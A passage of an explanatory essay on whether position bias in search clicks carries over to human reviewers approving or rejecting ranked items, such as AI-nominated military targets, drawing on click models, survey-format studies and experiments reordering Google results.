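# Does position bias in clicks carry over to item-by-item approval decisions?

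## Picking one item and approving each item are different tasks

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on how people treat the same item. For example, someone looking at ten search results is more likely to click a given link at rank 1 than the same link at rank 6. (Rank is an item's place in the displayed order. Rank 1 is the top, and "lower" means further down.) *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found this bias in a digital library that showed its recommendations in random order. Higher ranks drew more clicks, even though no rank had better items than another on average. The click rate at every rank also rose when the most relevant recommendation appeared there, by 29% on average.

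Now suppose a machine searches imagery and other intelligence for possible military targets and lists them with the strongest nominations at the top. A person goes down the list and approves or rejects each one. This example is simplified but has some basis in current practice. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that a Pentagon software platform called Maven Smart System helped the US military "pick and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the opening day of its 2026 campaign in Iran. Defense Department policy still requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes human analysts validating the labels that AI puts on objects. However, the ranking it describes is of the assets available to carry out a strike, and it mentions no queue with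 approve and reject buttons.

The top of a search page gets more clicks than it deserves, but that isn't enough to conclude that the top of such a queue gets more approvals than it deserves. Findings about web search do not always apply even to other clicking tasks. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) reports that established web-search assumptions fail in carousel interfaces, the sideways-scrolling rows common on streaming sites. Target review differs much more from web search than carousels do, so the click findings may not apply there either.

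### What changes between the tasks

Web search is close to a choose-one task, in which picking one item usually ends the search or displaces the others. Searchers can click more than one link, but few do. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, studied students answering ten questions with Google. On unaltered results pages, the students averaged 0.80 clicks per query and clicked both of the top two links in only 3 of 85 cases. Some interfaces allow only one click. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, studied search inside Gmail and Google Drive, where the results appear in an overlay that disappears at the first click. They also discarded every query without a click, so each list in their data has exactly one.

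In item-by-item review, the reviewer approves or rejects each item separately, and approving one does not rule out another unless approvals are scarce. If the reviewer knows that three aircraft are available and saves approvals for the best three nominations, the items are competing again. Even without competition, the quality of earlier items can shift the verdict on a later one, which is called a contrast effect. For example, a middling nomination may look worse after three excellent ones than after three very weak ones.

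The searcher can also stop early. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested four hypotheses against the resulting clicks. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. By contrast, a reviewer who finds a sound nomination at rank 1 still has nine more to judge, though fatigue or a deadline may cut the review short.

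Item-by-item approval also requires a decision on every item, which a search page does not. A "check all that apply" survey question falls between the two tasks. People can tick as many options as they like, so the options do not compete, but they don't have to answer for the ones they leave blank. A forced-choice question requires a yes or no for each option. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, ran 16 comparisons of the two formats among students at Washington State University. Students endorsed an average of 4.1 options per question in the check-all format and 5.0 in the forced-choice format. In the web surveys, the forced-choice format took them about two and a half times as long. Physically marking "no" took some of that extra time, but probably not all of it.

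Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, found the same thing in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 4,581 US adults about misfortunes. On average, respondents endorsed items at a rate 8 percentage points higher under forced choice. For example, 52% said yes when asked directly whether a mechanic or home repairman had ever overcharged them, while 36% ticked that item on a list.

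So requiring an answer on every item changes people's answers even when the items weren't competing with each other. This does not show that the requirement makes target reviewers more generous, because survey respondents who think harder about their own lives tend to remember more things that apply, while a reviewer may well find a reason to turn down a nomination after thinking harder about it.

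A blank on a checklist is also ambiguous. As Smyth and colleagues point out, the option may not apply, the respondent may be undecided, or the respondent may have overlooked it. An unclicked link is ambiguous too, but in click data an overlooked item always gets the same result as a rejected one, which is no click. In a review system, the result for an overlooked item depends on the default outcome, meaning whether an item that nobody has properly examined is approved, rejected or left pending. If a reviewer gets through six of ten nominations before the shift ends, one system might reject the other four automatically, another might offer a button that approves everything remaining, and a third might hold them for the next shift. The reviewer's attention was the same in each case, yet the items at ranks 7 to 10 are all rejected, all approved or all left pending. Neglect can therefore help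 items at the bottom of a review queue, which it cannot do on a search page. A reviewer's habits can also create a default, as when a hurried reviewer presses "approve" on whatever is left.

Last, the searcher and the reviewer may know different things about the order. Google's users have good reason to think rank 1 is the search engine's best guess. Joachims and colleagues exploited that belief by secretly swapping the top two results for some participants and reversing the whole page for others, and no participant suspected anything. A queue of nominations might be sorted by the machine's confidence, but it might also be sorted by urgency, military value or time of arrival. A reviewer can infer much from a nomination's position about whether it is correct only if the queue is sorted by confidence. A very valuable target with weak evidence could sit at the top of a list sorted by value,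 and a reviewer who does not know the sorting rule could easily mistake its position for a sign of strong evidence.

### Ten equally good items

Suppose that all ten items on a list are equally good, and all good enough to approve, but someone must click exactly one. The average click rate across the ranks is then 10%. It would still be 10% if the items were twice as good or all dreadful.

Suppose also that this person reads from the top and clicks the first acceptable item. Rank 1 then gets every click, which is the largest possible position bias. Yet the person has not misjudged any item. They would have thought as well of the item at rank 7 as of the one at rank 1 if they had reached it.

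Now suppose the same person, with the same reading habits and standards, reviews the list from the top and decides whether to approve each item. The approval rate by rank, meaning the share of items approved at each rank, is 100% at every rank if all ten items meet their standards and zero at every rank if none do. A reviewer can approve any number of items, so approving the item at rank 1 doesn't prevent them from approving the item at rank 7.

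The top item's whole advantage has disappeared even though the person is the same, so at least part of the advantage in clicks comes from the task. Competition alone does not produce it, because someone who read all ten links and picked one at random would give each rank 10% of the clicks. The top item has an advantage when people must pick one item, read downwards, and are free to stop.

Real click data have the same constraint. The email searches that Agarwal and colleagues analysed showed about six documents each and had one click each, so the average click rate was about one in six regardless of the documents' quality. People's choices also depend on the other results shown. When Joachims and colleagues reversed Google's results, putting weaker ones at the top, participants clicked on weaker results. Among clicks on the first five ranks, the average result clicked ranked 3.27 in quality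 according to independent judges (1 being the best), compared with 2.67 when the page was in its normal order or had only its top two results swapped. An approval is meant to be an absolute judgement of one item, but Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is hard to interpret that way and works better as a preference for one result over others the user saw.

### Two explanations that do not depend on picking one

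Apart from the effect of the task itself, position bias has two main explanations, and either could affect a reviewer who has to decide on every item.

The first is limited attention, which means that people examine items at some ranks less often or less carefully. Examining an item here means looking at it closely enough to judge it on its content. A reviewer might read the first four files in full, skim the next three, and only glance at the thumbnails of the last three. The decline can be gradual or sudden. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) uses a separate term, item-selection bias, for lists in which items below a certain rank have no chance of being examined.

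Position can also affect approvals through inferred ranker authority, which means that people take a high rank as evidence that the item is good. Click researchers call this trust bias. For example, a reviewer who reads all ten files with equal care might approve a blurred image at rank 1 because they assume it was ranked first for a good reason. The same reviewer would have rejected that image at rank 9.

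The term "trust bias" goes back to Joachims and colleagues, who noticed that participants looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Attention, at least as measured by where they looked, could not explain the gap, but trust may not explain all of it either. Judges had rated the top two results equally relevant on 29 of the results pages shown in normal order. Students clicked only the first result on nine of those pages and only the second on one. These numbers are tiny, and either trust in Google or indifference would explain them. Someone who sees two adequate links and wants only one may as well click the first. A reviewer facing two equally good nominations can approve both, so they don't have to choose between them.

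Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by fitting a model with one set of parameters for how often users examine each rank and another for the errors they make after examining a document. They estimated that most errors came from users taking irrelevant documents near the top to be relevant, and that users rarely passed over a relevant document because of its low rank once they had looked at it. They inferred this from click logs and did not ask users what they thought of each document.

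Relying on rank can be reasonable when the ranking is usually right. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user will respond to position, because a ranked list carries information. In target review, however, the reviewer is supposed to check the machine, and that check becomes less independent the more the reviewer treats the machine's ranking as evidence.

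### How a verdict can go wrong

A high approval rate at rank 1 might mean that reviewers are lenient there or that the nominations there are better. The approval threshold, which is how much evidence a reviewer requires before approving, helps distinguish these explanations. Two reviewers may study the same image and agree that it is 70% likely to show a missile launcher. If one approves anything above 60% and the other requires 90%, they will give opposite verdicts despite agreeing about the image.

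Discrimination is how well a reviewer's verdicts separate valid items from invalid ones, whatever the threshold. Suppose a queue has five valid nominations and five invalid ones. A reviewer who approves all ten and one who rejects all ten have thresholds at opposite extremes, but neither discriminates at all. A reviewer who approves the five valid ones and rejects the rest discriminates perfectly.

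A person's threshold for saying yes can change independently of discrimination, their ability to tell when yes is the right answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI recommendation and some without. The recommendations lowered the threshold for saying yes and had no significant effect on discrimination. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly separates the ability to tell good advice from bad and response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject AI advice regardless of its quality. Participants in these studies did not see a ranked queue, so it is unclear whether a place at the top of a list affects people like a mild recommendation.

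There are hints that position bias in clicks may not carry over to verdicts, but the evidence is mixed. In three experiments, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found that people clicked accurate results more at higher ranks, but their ratings of how trustworthy those results were did not vary with rank. Lau and Kennedy compared how often people endorsed the first option and the last. For a set of personality traits, the first option had a 14-point advantage on a checklist and none under forced choice. For misfortunes in the family, the advantage was between 6 and 7 points in both formats. Opinion poll options are not ordered by merit, so the effect that remained under forced choice is unlikely to come from people treating the order as authoritative.

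Which of the two explanations still applies when a person has to decide on every item, and what pattern would each produce in approval rates by rank? From here on, we assume that every item is recorded as approved or rejected, even if nobody has examined it.

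## Theory: what each explanation predicts for approval rates

Click researchers have already expressed both explanations as formulas, called click models, which give the probability that a person clicks an item at a given rank. Search companies use them to estimate a result's quality from clicks that partly depend on its rank. With a few changes, the same formulas predict approvals.

### Three click models

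The simplest is the position-based model, which covers limited attention and nothing else. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define it as the product of two probabilities:

P(click) = θ × γ

Here θ (theta) is the probability that the user examines the item, which depends only on its rank. γ (gamma) is the probability that the item is relevant, meaning that the user would want it after looking, and it depends only on the item and the search. Suppose users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 6 only 40% of the time. If half of users would want a link, 50% of users click it at rank 1 and 20% click it at rank 6.

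A click log shows the product of θ and γ but neither factor. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) calls this the characteristic problem of position-biased clicks. For example, a click rate of 20% fits both θ = 0.4 with γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8 with γ = 0.25.

The cascade model has no separate term for attention. Because its users leave at the first relevant result, anyone who clicks at rank 3 must have passed over ranks 1 and 2:

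P(click at rank 3) = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × γ₃

where γ₁ is the relevance of the item at rank 1, and so on. If each item has a 50% chance of being relevant, the click rates are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Most users never reach rank 3, because they have already found something. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, draw out a consequence: a relevant result at rank 3 will get very few clicks if the two above it are very relevant, and a lot if those two are irrelevant. The position-based model cannot tell these cases apart, since the rank is the same in both.

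The trust-bias model of Agarwal and colleagues keeps the θ of the position-based model but allows users to misjudge what they examine. It has two new probabilities, and both can vary with rank. A user who examines a relevant item judges it relevant with probability ε⁺, and a user who examines an irrelevant item mistakenly judges it relevant with probability ε⁻. So

P(click) = θ × [ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ)]

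The position-based model is the special case in which users never misjudge an item, so ε⁺ is 1 and ε⁻ is 0. The formula represents inferred ranker authority as higher values of ε⁺ and ε⁻ near the top of the list.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) rearranges this into a straight line, αγ + β. The intercept, β = θε⁻, is the click rate of an item that is certainly irrelevant. The slope, α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻), is how much higher the click rate is for an item that is certainly relevant. If users examine a rank half the time, with ε⁺ = 0.9 and ε⁻ = 0.2, then α is 0.35 and β is 0.10. Dividing the click rate by θ, the usual correction for limited attention, can't remove the effect of trust because it leaves ε⁺ and ε⁻ in place.

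The straight line is quite flexible. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that setting β to zero at every rank gives the position-based model, and setting α + β to zero below some rank describes a list where nobody sees the items below that rank.

### From clicks to approvals

In all three models an unexamined item gets no click, but in a review it still gets a verdict, so the formula needs another term:

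P(approve) = θ × P(approve if examined) + (1 − θ) × d

where d is the probability that an unexamined item ends up approved: 0 if the default is rejection, 1 if it is approval, and something in between if a hurried reviewer approves only some of the unread files.

Putting the trust-bias model into this formula gives αγ + β + (1 − θ)d, where γ is now the probability that the nomination is valid. The last term, which comes from the default outcome, adds the same amount to the approval rate of every item at that rank, valid or not. This could mislead anyone who fits a click model to approvals. In click data, a high click rate for worthless items is a sign of misjudgement, but a system that approves by default also approves worthless items at the bottom of the queue that nobody reads. In a fitted click model, these approvals would appear as trust in those ranks.

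The cascade model assumes that users leave after a click, which doesn't apply to item-by-item approval. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, extended the model to users who click more than once by adding a probability, λ (lambda), that a user returns to the list and keeps reading after a click. With three items that each have a 50% chance of being relevant, λ = 0 gives the cascade model's click rates of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Raising λ to 0.5 gives 50%, 37.5% and 28%. A reviewer who goes on to the next nomination after each approval has a λ of 1. At that value, users examine every rank and each item gets 50%, so the position bias disappears.

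The cascade model explained the clicks at early ranks in Craswell and Taylor's data better than a simple decay of attention did. Of the two explanations, decaying attention is the one that would carry over to approvals. But the cascade model does less well at the bottom of the page, where a tired reviewer is most likely to stop reading.

The term comes back if approvals are scarce: a reviewer who takes the first three nominations that are good enough behaves like a cascade user with three clicks to spend. (So might a voter with several votes and a long ballot.)

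People also stop reading for reasons unrelated to having found something. In Chapelle and Zhang's model, users who are not satisfied by a result continue to the next with a fixed probability, which the paper calls perseverance. On 58 million search sessions, the model predicted click rates at rank 1 most accurately when perseverance was 0.9. At that value, a user who is never satisfied reaches rank 10 only 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A reviewer is expected to finish the list, so their perseverance should be higher, but it remains in the formula when the task changes to approval, unlike satisfaction.

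A θ estimated from a search engine's logs may not suit reviewers, because it may include the effect of users who left because they were satisfied. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020), in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, show in simulations how much the choice of model matters. They simulated millions of clicks, some from users who followed the position-based model and some from users who followed a version of the cascade model, and then tried to recover the quality of the results. Correcting for position bias with the position-based model came close to the best possible performance when users followed that model. When users followed the cascade version, the same correction still beat no correction but fell clearly short of the best possible performance.

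### Comparing items of equal quality

If a ranking is good, raw approval rates will be lower further down the list even if rank has no effect on the reviewer. Suppose that 90% of the nominations at rank 1 are valid, but only 30% of those at rank 10 are. A reviewer with no position bias approves 90% of valid nominations and 20% of invalid ones at every rank. This reviewer would approve 83% of the nominations at rank 1 and 41% of those at rank 10.

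Now suppose that the reviewer examines only half of the nominations at rank 10 and the system approves the rest. The approval rate there rises to 71%, so position is helping the nominations at the bottom. But the rate is still lower than the 83% at rank 1, so someone looking only at the raw rates would conclude that reviewers favour the top. Chapelle and Zhang warn of the same problem in click data, where the click rate at a rank reflects both position bias and how relevant the results at that rank usually are.

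Separating the effect of rank from the effect of the items requires seeing the same items at different ranks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves this for a family of models that is common in industry. If every item appears at only one rank, a high click rate at rank 1 could come from the rank or from the items, and no amount of data will settle which. It is enough for items to link the ranks in a chain. If some items appear at both rank 1 and rank 2, and others at both rank 2 and rank 3, then ranks 1 and 3 can be compared even though no item appeared at both.

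Similar items can also substitute for identical ones, but only if the recorded features include everything that affects both where the items were placed and how people respond to them. Otherwise, two nominations that look alike in the data may look different to the reviewer.

Without such comparisons, even a good fit can be misleading. Guo and colleagues tested a model with no position bias, in which users examine every result and each document has its own click rate. On more than four million search sessions, it predicted clicks almost as well as the model with λ (its average log-likelihood was −1.40 against −1.33, where closer to zero is better and a crude baseline scored −3.53). This doesn't show that position hardly matters, because nobody had moved the documents around for the test. A document that usually stood at rank 1 could have a high click rate because of its rank, and the model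 would count this as relevance.

An invalid nomination that the ranker places first probably looks convincing, so it may fool even a reviewer who ignores rank. An invalid nomination at rank 10 may be obviously wrong. Reviewers would then approve more of the invalid nominations at the top than at the bottom, which inferred ranker authority also predicts. The trust-bias model is open to this objection because its error probabilities depend on rank and not on the document. A fair test has to put the same convincing invalid nomination at both ranks.

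### A worked example

Suppose the nominations at the top and bottom are equally good. When the reviewer examines a nomination, they approve it 90% of the time if it is valid and 20% of the time if it is invalid. They examine every nomination at the top (θ = 1) and half of those at the bottom (θ = 0.5).

If the default is rejection, the approval rates at the bottom are half what they would be if every nomination were examined, at 45% for valid nominations and 10% for invalid ones. If the default is approval, the unexamined half are all approved, so the rates are 95% and 60%.

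Either way, the verdicts separate valid from invalid nominations less well. At the top the two rates are 70 percentage points apart, and at the bottom they are 35 points apart under both defaults. An unexamined valid nomination has the same chance of approval as an unexamined invalid one, so mixing in unexamined nominations must weaken discrimination. (This assumes that the reviewer learns nothing at all about them. A glance at a thumbnail might be enough to reject the worst.)

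Differences in percentage points are an awkward measure of discrimination, however, because they shrink when both rates approach 0% or 100%. Log-odds avoid this. A 90% approval rate means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A 20% approval rate means odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of about −1.4. The gap of 3.58 between the two measures how well the reviewer tells valid items from invalid ones. At the bottom of the list, the gap falls to 2.00 if the default is rejection and to 2.54 if the default is approval.

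Inferred ranker authority changes the approval threshold instead. Suppose the reviewer examines every nomination, and a high rank adds 1 to the log-odds of approval at the top while a low rank subtracts 1 at the bottom. At the top, the reviewer approves 96% of valid nominations and 40% of invalid ones. At the bottom, the rates are 77% and 8%. The log-odds gap between valid and invalid nominations is still 3.58 at both ends, so the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but demands less evidence at the top.

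Adding to the log-odds is a modelling choice. Hager and colleagues describe industry click models that also add a number for the rank to a number for the item. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) instead simulates trust by multiplying the click probability by up to 1.6 at rank 1. Multiplying works when click rates are low, but multiplying a 90% approval rate by even 1.3 gives 117%, which is impossible.

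The table also shows the share of approved nominations that are valid, assuming a queue with equal numbers of valid and invalid nominations. Agarwal and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how much to trust a click at each rank.

| Situation | Valid approved | Invalid approved | Log-odds gap | Approvals that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examined, no authority | 90% | 20% | 3.58 | 82% |
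| Half examined, the rest rejected | 45% | 10% | 2.00 | 82% |
| Half examined, the rest approved | 95% | 60% | 2.54 | 61% |
| All examined, authority at the top | 96% | 40% | 3.58 | 70% |
| All examined, authority at the bottom | 77% | 8% | 3.58 | 90% |

If the default is rejection, neglect doesn't make approvals less reliable. Reviewers miss half of the valid nominations they would have approved, but 82% of their approvals are valid, the same as with full attention. If the default is approval, only 61% are valid. In target review, neglect would therefore cause reviewers to overlook more real targets if the default is rejection, and lead to more strikes on things that are not targets if the default is approval.

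Reviewers can also neglect the bottom of a list without changing the average approval rate, so a flat rate does not show that they are reading the whole list. Suppose half the nominations are valid, and a reviewer who examines everything approves 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, or 55% overall. At the bottom of the list, the reviewer examines only half the nominations and approves 55% of the others at random, having learned that roughly that many pass. The approval rate there is still 55%, but it has fallen to 72.5% for valid nominations and risen to 37.5% for invalid ones.

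The authority figures may also explain why, in Agarwal and colleagues' estimates, trust made users accept irrelevant documents near the top but hardly ever made them miss relevant ones lower down. Trust could work in both directions and still produce this pattern, because the same shift in the threshold affects the two kinds of document differently. If users accept relevant documents 99% of the time when rank has no influence, moving the threshold by 1 in either direction keeps that rate between 97% and 99.6%. The same change moves the rate for irrelevant documents between 8% and 40%. The rate for relevant documents is already close to 100%, and the threshold would have to move much further before that rate fell noticeably.

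### When trust leads to skimming

We have assumed so far that a trusting reviewer reads every file and then gives the machine's ranking some weight. Trust could also make the reviewer read some files less carefully. Someone who thinks the top nominations are nearly always right may approve them after a glance and save their attention for the doubtful ones further down.

Suppose this reviewer examines all of the nominations at the bottom but only half of those at the top, and approves the other half unexamined. At the top, approval rates are 95% for valid nominations and 60% for invalid ones. At the bottom, they are 90% and 20%. If half of the nominations are valid, the average approval rate is 78% at the top and 55% at the bottom. Ordinary authority gave a similar pattern, 68% and 43%, so the two are easy to confuse from averages alone. They differ in the log-odds gap between valid and invalid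 nominations, which is 2.54 at the top and 3.58 at the bottom for the skimming reviewer, but 3.58 in both places under authority.

Economists' models of "rational inattention" give some reason to expect skimming of this sort. In these models, people choose what to look at according to the task, the rewards and the effort of looking. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* drew on these models because its participants gathered evidence differently depending on their task. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* worked out the best way to divide attention when choosing one of three options. In its model, an option that starts to look better than the others attracts more attention and is more likely to be chosen.

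That makes sense when only one option can win, since there is little point in studying the likely losers. In item-by-item review, the reviewer has no such reason to focus on the best-looking nomination. Reading a nomination will seldom change the verdict if it is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. A reviewer with limited time gains most from reading the borderline cases, which will often be in the middle of a queue sorted by confidence. Attention could then be lowest at both ends of the list, unlike on a search page, which is another reason not to borrow θ from click data.

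The reviewer may also treat unread files differently depending on their rank. If they read half of the files at each end, approve the unread ones at the top and reject the unread ones at the bottom, approval rates are 95% and 60% at the top, and 45% and 10% at the bottom. These averages look like an extreme case of authority, even though the machine's ranking did not affect the reviewer's decision on any file they read.

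### Tests that separate the explanations

Shuffling the nominations makes the items at each rank equal on average, but it cannot identify the cause of any position bias that remains. Agarwal and colleagues note that randomised results are not enough to estimate their model. The same is true of approvals, even when the experimenters know which nominations are valid, because each rank has only two approval rates and at least three unknown quantities. For example, approval rates of 45% for valid nominations and 10% for invalid ones could come from a reviewer who examines half of the files and, of those, approves 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. They could also come from a reviewer who reads every file but is stricter and less discerning.

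Reversing the default shows what share of nominations went unexamined. In the worked example, changing the default from rejection to approval raises the approval rate at the bottom of the list from 45% to 95% for valid nominations and from 10% to 60% for invalid ones. Both rise by 50 points, the share of nominations that nobody examined. In general, the difference between the approval rates under the two defaults at a given rank is 1 − θ. This holds only if people read the same way under both defaults. A reviewer who knows that unread nominations will be approved may well try harder to reach the end of the list.

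The table gives the predictions for four changes to the review. "Secretly shuffled" means reviewers still believe the machine has ranked the list, and "openly shuffled" means they know the order is random. The position effect is the difference in treatment between equally good nominations at the top and bottom.

| Explanation | Order secretly shuffled | Order openly shuffled | Default reversed | Full reading enforced |
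|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention, unread items rejected | Bottom still loses approvals | Bottom still loses approvals | Bottom gains approvals | Effect disappears |
| Limited attention, unread items approved | Bottom still gains approvals | Bottom still gains approvals | Bottom loses approvals | Effect disappears |
| Inferred ranker authority | Top still favoured | Effect disappears | No change | Top still favoured |
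| Trust leads to skimming at the top, unread items approved | Top still favoured, with weak discrimination there | Effect disappears | Top loses approvals if the system sets the default; no change if the reviewer presses "approve" out of habit | Effect disappears |

The secret shuffle confirms a position effect but does not distinguish between the explanations. The most useful pair of tests for that is the open shuffle and enforced reading. If only enforced reading removes the effect, that suggests limited attention, and if only the open shuffle removes it, that suggests authority. If each test removes it on its own, reviewers were probably skimming the items they trusted. If neither does, the cause is something else, such as a contrast effect or an approval threshold that drifts during a shift.

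Real results would fit these predictions less neatly. Reviewers may neglect the bottom of a list partly because they believe the items there are poor, in which case an open shuffle would reduce the neglect. A secret shuffle can't go on for long, because reviewers who keep finding bad nominations at rank 1 will stop trusting the order. Enforced reading is the hardest to carry out, because software can keep a file open for thirty seconds before it accepts a verdict but cannot make reviewers think about it.

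### When rank is good evidence

Trusting rank can still reduce a reviewer's errors if the ranking is good. Take 100 nominations at rank 1, of which 90 are valid. A reviewer who ignores rank makes 11 errors, missing 9 valid nominations and approving 2 invalid ones. With the authority effect from the worked example, the reviewer misses between 3 and 4 valid nominations and approves 4 invalid ones, for a total of fewer than 8 errors. If only 50 of the 100 were valid, the same leniency would raise the total from 15 errors to 22.

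Even with the good ranking, the number of wrong approvals has doubled. In this example, leniency at the top is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed target. A search engine user who clicks a useless link loses a few seconds, but approving a strike on the wrong building is far worse than overlooking a launcher. The argument that makes trust reasonable in search may therefore fail in target review, even if the two rankings are equally accurate.

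Rank must also give the reviewer new information. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a nomination is valid, and the image raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that valid nominations reach the top of the list three times as often as invalid ones. If the machine relied on a radio intercept that the reviewer hasn't seen, and its errors are unrelated to anything misleading in the image, the reviewer can multiply the odds by three to get 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the machine used only the same image and detected nothing that the reviewer missed, the probability is still 80%. A reviewer who requires 90% and multiplies anyway will approve a nomination they should have rejected, because they have counted the image twice.

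Even when the machine and the reviewer see the same image, the machine may pick up a pattern that no human eye would catch. Its rank would then be useful even to a careful reviewer. But the reviewer seldom knows how much of the machine's confidence comes from things they have already taken into account. To judge this, the reviewer needs to know how often the machine is right among nominations that look the same to them, which a past accuracy figure does not show.

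The machine's judgment can also be counted twice after the reviewer has finished. In the radio intercept case, the reviewer correctly arrives at odds of 12 to 1, which already take the machine's ranking into account. A commander then receives both the reviewer's assessment and the ranking, and treats them as independent opinions. The commander multiplies 12 by 3, gets odds of 36 to 1 and believes the nomination is 97% likely to be valid, when the correct figure is still 92%. The commander's calculation would have been correct if the reviewer had ignored the ranking.

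Whether the reviewer should use the rank depends on what the review is for. If the reviewer's verdict is final and nobody will combine it with the machine's score, the reviewer should use all the available evidence, including the rank if it adds something new. If the verdict is a second opinion on the machine, the reviewer should judge the file without the rank. One way to serve both purposes is to have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the rank, so that whoever makes the final decision can count each judgment once, with its proper weight.

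## Experiments with search results and shopping lists

A click on a search result is usually a decision to look further, made after reading only a title and a line or two of text. The nearest equivalent in a review queue is opening a nomination's file, not approving it. Most click experiments therefore show which items people open but provide little evidence about what people conclude after reading them. Two studies of online shopping recorded both.

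### Rearranging Google's results

Joachims and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's results in an experiment that produced usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students. Six students saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) describes the same experiment at greater length and compares the students' clicks with the opinions of independent judges, who decided which of the top two results looked more promising. The table shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

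| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Across both orders combined, the better result won 34 out of 36 times when it came first and 9 out of 24 times when it came second. If the students had ignored position, the two rates would have been similar. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few people.

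The 2005 paper concluded that students had "substantial trust" in the search engine. The 2007 paper is more careful and only conjectures that trust was the reason. The caution is justified. The case for trust relies on students having looked at the top two results almost equally often, but that is an average over all the pages they saw. Before clicking the top result, the 29 students in an earlier phase of the study, who used Google normally, had looked at the second result only 57% of the time. (The true figure is probably a little higher. The eye tracker registered a look at the top result itself before only 91% of the clicks on it.)

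So in a good share of cases the student had not read the second result before clicking the first, and could not have preferred one to the other. That part of the top result's advantage comes from students being free to stop reading rather than from trust.

When the results were reversed, students looked further down the page, but not far enough to make up for the reversed order. The average rank they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. On a page of ten, it would have moved to about 8.3 if they had kept choosing the same results. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, so some of them evidently saw that the results were poor and gave up on the page.

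*In Google We Trust* (2007), by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, is the best-known paper on this design. It used the same three orders and ten search tasks, and concluded that college students trusted Google's positioning more than their own judgement of the results. Five of its six authors also worked on the 2007 paper by Joachims and colleagues, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

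Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (2008), had 30 science students in Dublin answer 16 computing questions using a replica of Google that the students thought was real. The replica returned some lists in the normal order and others reversed. Google's top-ranked result drew 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. Its tenth-ranked result drew 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. A separate group of 14 students saw the results in shuffled order, ranked them, and mostly agreed with Google about which were best, so the students who clicked on the reversed lists were often passing over results that their peers could recognise as better.

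Keane and colleagues doubt that trust fully explains the bias. They suggest that people may "satisfice", or stop at the first result that seems good enough, much as in the cascade model. That would explain why the bias was only partial, since people keep looking when nothing near the top is good enough. They also cite an earlier experiment in which O'Brien and Keane found the same bias when the results appeared as a simple text list. Because the Dublin study didn't use eye tracking, it can't distinguish people who never saw the best result from people who saw it and preferred Google's choice. If satisficing explains the bias, little of it should carry over to item-by-item review.

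Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the original experiment about a decade later with 25 students at a German university (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, 2018). The students could not type their own queries and worked from prepared pages in the normal, swapped or reversed order. Those with reversed pages looked at each page for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for those with normal pages. Overall, these students found the best result far more often than the Dublin students had. The best result received about 80% of first clicks when it was at rank 1, 55% at rank 2 and 50% at rank 10.

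In the statistical analysis, position had a larger effect than relevance on where the German students looked. Relevance had a much larger effect on what they clicked, though the effect of position was still significant. This gives some support to the idea that people judge fairly what they have read. However, the relevance scores came from the students themselves, who rated each result after finishing the task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but it may have inflated the link between relevance and clicks, because a student who had clicked a result and found the answer there would naturally rate it as relevant.

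Half of the German students' first clicks went to the best result when it was at the bottom of the page, compared with only a tenth of the Dublin students'. The German study's authors point out that most of their participants studied library and information science and may have taken courses on web searching. They also suggest that people had become better at searching. The tasks may also have contributed to the difference, because half of the German tasks asked for a particular website, such as the homepage of Hamburg's zoo, and the right result for such a task is often obvious from its title.

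### Seeing the best result and passing over it

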